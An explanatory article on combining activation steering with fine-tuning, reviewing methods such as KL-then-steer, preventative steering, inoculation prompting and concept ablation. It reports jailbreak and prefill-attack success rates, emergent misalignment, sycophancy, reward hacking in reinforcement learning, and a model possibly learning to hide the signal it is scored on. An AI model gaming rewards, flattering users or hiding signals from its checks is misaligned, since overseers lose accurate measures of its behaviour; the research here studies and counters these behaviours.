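The number of test questions limits how small a loss these tests can detect. If a model scores 70% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,100 questions. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers to each one usually makes the estimated difference more precise.

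## Combining steering with training

Developers can use steering and training on the same model, and the order of the steps affects the result. Adila and colleagues gained little from training weights and activation edits together on one objective. Other combinations use the two methods for different purposes. For example, training can make a model less sensitive to a vector's side effects, and a vector can keep the model from learning an unwanted behavior during training.

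### Training a model to tolerate steering

Steering can damage a model's answers partly because the later layers never received steered activations in training. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, address this with KL-then-steer (KTS), which trains the model with vectors present and steers it afterward. The training minimizes

E_v [ KL( p_v(· | x) ‖ p0(· | x) ) ],

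where p0 is the original model without steering, p_v is the model in training with the vector v added, and x is text from a general question-answering dataset. E_v averages over many vectors.

The KL term in KTS compares steered with unsteered outputs, and there is no reward to weigh against it. It is used to reduce the shift that the steering vector causes, whereas the penalty in KL-regularized fine-tuning limits how far the reward moves the model from p0.

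Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a concept at random, such as crime or anger, and build a difference-in-means vector from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences.
2. Multiply the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, and add it to the activations.
3. Update a rank-128 LoRA so that the steered output moves closer to the original model's.
4. On some batches, leave the vector out, so that the model also keeps its abilities when nobody is steering it.

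The training text consists of ordinary requests, so the vector still affects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. KTS relies on the fact that a KL penalty protects only the kinds of prompts it covers. If this training worked perfectly on every prompt, steering would no longer do anything.

Stickland and colleagues tested KTS on Llama-2-7b-chat with a vector for harmlessness. They attacked the model with ordinary jailbreaks and with prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which uses a 10-point scale. In this study, a negative steering strength makes the model more cautious.

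| Model | Strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO with LoRA | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KTS and DPO combined | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

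The cleanest comparison is at a steering multiplier of −0.75, where both steered models resisted attacks equally well. KTS recovered about a quarter of the helpfulness that the original model lost when steered. The paper's summary says that the best combination prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the jailbreak success rate fell from 20.3% to 13.5%, which is only about a third.

DPO alone stopped more jailbreaks than steering the KTS model did, with equal or better helpfulness. DPO's loss derives from the KL-regularized objective, so this result favors training over steering. However, only half of the DPO data was the harmlessness pairs used to build the vector. The other half taught the model to prefer GPT-4's answers to its own, and GPT-4 also judged the MT-Bench answers. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering usefully supplements LoRA fine-tuning but doesn't replace it.

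A model trained once with KTS can be steered with several vectors. The researchers added an anti-sycophancy vector to the same KTS model and asked it multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a random answer. They report that the model's preference for the suggested answer fell by 45% and its accuracy improved.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and steer only on suspicious prompts. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified every MT-Bench question as safe and flagged 70% of the adversarial prompts. Steering the original model only on flagged prompts worked about as well as steering the KTS model on every prompt. A developer who already runs such a classifier may therefore have little need for KTS.

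### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning can give a model unwanted traits. For example, *Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers to math problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. These changes correlated strongly with shifts in the models' activations along the corresponding persona vectors.

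"Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models" compares two ways to reduce unwanted traits that a model acquires during fine-tuning. A developer can subtract the trait's vector whenever the trained model runs, or add the vector during training and remove it afterward, a method called preventative steering. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to fit the examples. Both methods reduced the traits. Subtracting the vector after training lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering reportedly caused little or no loss.

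One reader of their summary disputed this, pointing out that in the results for the evil trait, a strength of 1 reduced the trait score from about 90 to about 50 but also reduced MMLU from about 58% to about 50%. An 8-point drop would be a large loss in exchange for removing less than half of the trait.

The researchers' follow-up supports their original claim, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on 1,000 facts more recent than its original training data, which raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Steering after training and preventative steering could each bring hallucination back to its starting level. At the strengths needed, accuracy on the new facts was 37% with steering after training and 79% with preventative steering. MMLU scores fell substantially only with steering after training.

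Preventative steering was also tested during training on correct medical answers, which don't teach any bad trait. The model scored 72.4% on MMLU before training, 68.8% after ordinary training and 72.3% after training with the evil vector. The test was preliminary, but it gave no sign that preventative steering harms a model when the data are clean.

An independent audit also found little change in MMLU but much weaker suppression of the traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, raising the trait scores to 89–100%. The table gives the scores after training with preventative steering at a strength of 3, the highest they tried.

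| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength increased, far less than the 8 points in the reader's objection, but the audit didn't test the evil trait. The traits may have persisted because the audit added the vector at only one layer, while the follow-up added it at every layer.

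Preventative steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. The size of the change depended on the trait, and for sycophancy, refusals rose on some safety benchmarks and fell on others. MMLU and coherence scores did not show these changes, so preventative steering needs the same specificity tests as ordinary steering.

### Explaining away part of the reward

The persona experiments used supervised examples, but the same idea applies to KL-regularized training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat a reward as a sum of log scores, one for each concept it favors. If c_i(y) is the score of response y for concept i, the exponential tilt becomes

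p*(y) ∝ p0(y) · Π c_i(y)^(1/β).

Suppose one of these concepts is flattery, which the developer never meant to reward. If a steering vector already multiplies the model's probabilities by about the same factor as the flattery term during training, the weights have to supply only the other factors. The extra flattery disappears when the developer removes the vector. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept.

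For example, suppose 20% of the base model's responses flatter the user, and the reward multiplies the odds of flattery by 4.

| Effect of the vector on the odds | What the weights learn | Flattery after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | × 4 | 50% |
| × 3 | × 1.33 | 25% |
| × 8 | × 0.5 | 11% |

In the last row, the vector adds more flattery than the reward encourages, so training counteracts the excess and the model ends up flattering less than it did at the start.

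This calculation assumes that the effects of the vector and the weight changes multiply, and that the base model in the KL penalty runs without the vector. If the developer steers both models, the vector also shifts the training target, and the weights again learn the full factor of 4.

Bhalla and colleagues tested steering during DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. They altered the training data for 5% of the prompts to teach a trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. Steering toward the trait during DPO substantially reduced how often the finished model showed it, as did subtracting a score for the trait from the reward.

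They then tried to stop the model from learning formatting habits, such as bold text and emojis, from a real preference dataset. Subtracting a score from the reward and removing the relevant tokens from the data worked more consistently than steering. Subtraction may be simpler for a developer who already trains on a reward, but the model may learn to hide the signal it is scored on, a risk that Meek and colleagues raised.

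### Using a prompt instead of a vector

Inoculation prompting replaces the vector with an instruction. The developer adds a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and leaves it out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) similarly explains that this works because the instruction already makes the model show the trait, which reduces the pressure on the weights to learn it in general.

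Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers, using supervised LoRA with no KL penalty. To match the methods' strengths, they also made a version of the data written entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. They chose settings at which each method kept about half of the capitalization. The table gives scores for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

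| Training data | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Intensely evil answers | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

The methods protected the model about equally well, but neither was very selective, since both also blocked about half of a harmless habit, the use of capitals. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of both the evil behavior and the capitals.

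Preventative steering and inoculation prompting differed much more on a model that was already evil. When Grant and colleagues continued training such a model on intensely evil answers, preventative steering left its evil score 61 points lower than unprotected training did, while inoculation prompting made a difference of less than 1 point. For inoculation prompting, they drew each instruction at random from a set of three. A single fixed instruction worked better, but in a comparable test it lowered the score by only 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for preventative steering. The ranking also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting reduced the evil score to 0.9 and preventative steering only to 55.8.

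The gradients help explain why preventative steering can remove an existing trait. On evil answers, ordinary training pushes activations further along the evil vector. Adding that vector during training moves them further than fits the examples, so training pushes them back. When the vector was removed after training, the model's activations were lower along it than before training, as in the last row of the flattery example. Inoculation prompts reduced the push along the vector to about zero but didn't reverse it.

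The loss on the training answers shows the same difference. Inoculation prompts lowered it from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, which fits the idea that the prompt explains the trait away. Preventative steering raised it to 3.97 nats at the strength used in the table. The vector overshoots, and correcting for the overshoot seems to provide part of the protection.

### Comparison with a KL penalty

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, added a KL penalty to the comparison. In each of nine experiments, the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice, and the aim was to keep only the wanted one. The KL method was supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for diverging from the original model on ordinary conversations.

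The KL penalty did worst overall, even though Riché and colleagues picked the best of three coefficients for every experiment. The penalty restrains any change on ordinary prompts, so it hinders both the wanted change, speaking French, and the unwanted one, giving harmful advice. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting were better at allowing wanted changes while limiting unwanted ones.

This result shows that a KL penalty is poorly suited to separating two traits that the same data teach. It doesn't show that KL-regularized fine-tuning on a reward is worse than steering, because the experiments used no reward and the confidence intervals are wide.

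Riché and colleagues also proposed a third option, an inoculation adapter. They train a LoRA on examples of the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second LoRA learns the task. Only the second LoRA stays in the finished model. Adapters gave the best combinations on average, though the intervals leave the size of the advantage uncertain. Adapters can also handle traits that a prompt doesn't bring out. In one experiment, the researchers taught the model a cipher that it couldn't use when asked, so instructing it to use the cipher gave no protection.

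Another weakness of inoculation prompts is that similar prompts can bring the trait back after training, even one that tells the model not to be evil. The basic version of the adapter created no new triggers of this kind in the three experiments that tested for them.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite of preventative steering. It removes the unwanted direction from the activations while the model trains. The method comes from kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It has three steps:

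1. Find directions that the model might use for the unwanted solution. The researchers compared activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, or used a sparse autoencoder, and then read example texts to judge what each direction represents.
2. Fine-tune with those directions removed. For a direction u of length 1, this changes an activation a to a − (u·a)u and also removes the part of the gradient that lies along u.
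3. Stop removing them and run the finished model normally.

The experiments covered three tasks, all with supervised training and no reward. The first was emergent misalignment in models trained to write insecure code. The method reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 on Mistral-Small-24B, and the models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples gave a worse trade-off between reducing misalignment and learning the task, so the method didn't work simply by making the models learn less.

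The other two tasks had a misleading pattern in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit the grammar of a sentence, but the right answer always matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The test data reversed these patterns, and the method raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed when the two questions concerned subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions for such similar concepts.

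A reader named Kei asked why adding a direction during training can have similar results to removing it. An example suggests an answer. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along the unwanted direction, and fitting the training examples requires a component of 5.

| During training | What the later layers receive at first | Pressure on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | Raise the component to 5 |
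| Add 4 | 5 | None |
| Remove the direction | 0 | None, because raising the component has no effect |

With either intervention, the component is still 1 when the developer stops intervening. Adding more than 4 would push it below 1, but removing the direction can't.

This can't be the whole explanation. Grant and colleagues removed only the gradient along the evil vector, at every layer, and left the activations alone. The model still became almost as evil, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0, so it must have learned the trait in some other way. Concept ablation also changes the activations and usually removes several directions, and one of these differences may explain why it works. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods closely enough to say which is better for a given problem.

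### Ranking wrong answers with a vector

Training can also use a steering vector to determine which answers to favor. This could help GRPO, which normally gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is wrong.

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, rank the wrong answers by how much their activations resemble those of correct ones:

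1. Before training, collect correct and wrong answers from the model and subtract the average activation on the wrong ones from the average on the correct ones. Scale the result to length 1 to get v.
2. During training, score each answer by its average projection v·a over the second half of its tokens.
3. Rescale the scores within each group to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the result z.
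4. Add 0.1 · z to the advantage of every wrong answer. The advantage is GRPO's measure of how much better an answer did than its group.

When every answer in a group is wrong, an answer with z = 1.5 gets an advantage of 0.15 instead of 0, and one with z = −1 gets −0.1. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The method uses the vector only to score answers, never to steer the model.

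The experiments used GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.005). The table gives accuracy without and with the vector.

| Model | Grade-school math | Harder math | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.7% → 78.4% | 40.2% → 41.8% | 14.0% → 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% → 91.0% | 52.3% → 54.1% | 37.2% → 35.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.8% → 84.5% | 36.7% → 38.9% | 21.1% → 21.1% |

Accuracy improved in all six comparisons on mathematics, but most of the gains were small. Repeating the first comparison with three random seeds gave an average gain of 0.5 points, within the variation between runs. In the same test, an existing method that uses the model's uncertainty about each token gained 1.0 point, and combining the two methods gained 1.3.

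The score is also a proxy reward. Wrong answers score higher when their activations look like those of correct answers, so a model could learn to produce such activations without reasoning any better. The small weight of 0.1 limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

The vectors helped more in supervised fine-tuning, which had no KL penalty. For each training example, Chen and colleagues computed the difference between the model's activations on the reference answer and on its own answer. They rotated the activations slightly in that direction during training. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on grade-school math from 58.8% to 62.8%. With examples from a teacher that writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a harder math test rose from 18.1% to 33.5%.

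A vector that helps in training may be useless for steering. When the researchers added the average of these vectors to the ordinarily fine-tuned model at inference, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 59.1% to 44.4%. They suggest that during training the vector supplies the style of the reference answers, so the weights can learn what makes the answers correct. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with their finding that training changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector.

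The method worked less well on programming. The direction toward the reference solutions pointed partly away from the direction toward code that passed its tests (cosine similarity −0.45). Imitating the reference solutions more closely was apparently the wrong goal there.

### Training after building steering into the weights

Developers can write some steering edits into the weights, so that the model needs no intervention when it runs. Suppose a weight matrix W adds Wz to the activation, where z is the input to W. To strengthen the part of this output that lies along a direction d of length 1, the edit adds a · d(dᵀWz), where a is the strength. The result equals

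(W + a · ddᵀW) z,

so replacing W with W + a · ddᵀW has the same effect. This edit scales a component that is already there. An ordinary steering vector adds a constant instead, which requires a separate bias term.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive later training of all the weights. They built a preference for short answers into five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the models further, either on general example answers or with PPO and a public reward model. The table gives the average answer length across the five models when the prompt asked for a brief answer.

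| Model | Tokens per response |
|---|---|
| Original | 107.8 |
| Steered | 60.7 |
| Steered, then supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 |
| Steered, then PPO | 59.4 |
| Original, then PPO | 95.9 |

The steered models' answers remained short after PPO. PPO alone shortened the original models' answers by only 12 tokens, so most of the effect came from the edit. The effect was weaker on average after supervised fine-tuning, and how much of it remained varied considerably by model. The two kinds of training used different datasets, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves steering better.

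The training data probably matter more than the algorithm. Glass and colleagues also tested an edit that made the models refuse less often, and it lost much more of its effect under supervised fine-tuning than the edit for short answers did. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, which directly opposed the edit, while few examples opposed short answers.

Even where the old behavior returned, the edit was still in the weights. Later training reversed at most 0.79% of it in any run. The models had learned another way to produce the behavior, so finding the edit in the weights doesn't show that steering still works. Developers have to test the model's behavior again after every round of training.

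### Practical costs

The combinations also differ in what a developer needs in order to use and undo them.

| Method | Access to activations | Adjustable for each request | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at inference | Whenever the model runs | Yes | Set the strength to 0 |
| KL-then-steer | In training and whenever the model runs | Yes | Set the strength to 0, and reload the old weights to undo the training |
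| Preventative steering or concept ablation | In training only | No | Reload the old weights |
| Inoculation prompting | None | No | Reload the old weights |
| Steering built into the weights | To find the direction | No | Reload the old weights, or reverse the edit if it only scaled a direction |

All of these methods add little computation when serving the model. A steering vector requires one addition per number in the activation at each steered layer, and a server can add a different vector to each request in a batch. Stickland and colleagues note that rank-1 LoRA is nearly as efficient. A separate classifier can add far more overhead than the vector it controls. Llama Guard 2 roughly doubled the number of parameters in Stickland and colleagues' system, although a small classifier on the model's own activations adds almost nothing.

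Unlike steering at inference, preventative steering requires a new training run for each strength tested. Concept ablation also requires someone to interpret the directions. Preventative steering and concept ablation both produce models with ordinary weights, which existing software can serve without changes.

Many developers can't access a model's activations because they use it through a company's interface. Inoculation prompting still works for them if the company offers fine-tuning, and Grant and colleagues note that earlier experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For developers with access to activations, Glass and colleagues recommend steering at inference over building the edit into the weights, because they can recompute the vector after each round of training.

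Inoculation prompting has also worked in production reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. They also point out that in reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised training, the model writes its own training answers, so an instruction to misbehave can lead it to explore bad strategies it would not otherwise have tried. Preventative steering would probably have the same problem, because the steered model would write the answers.
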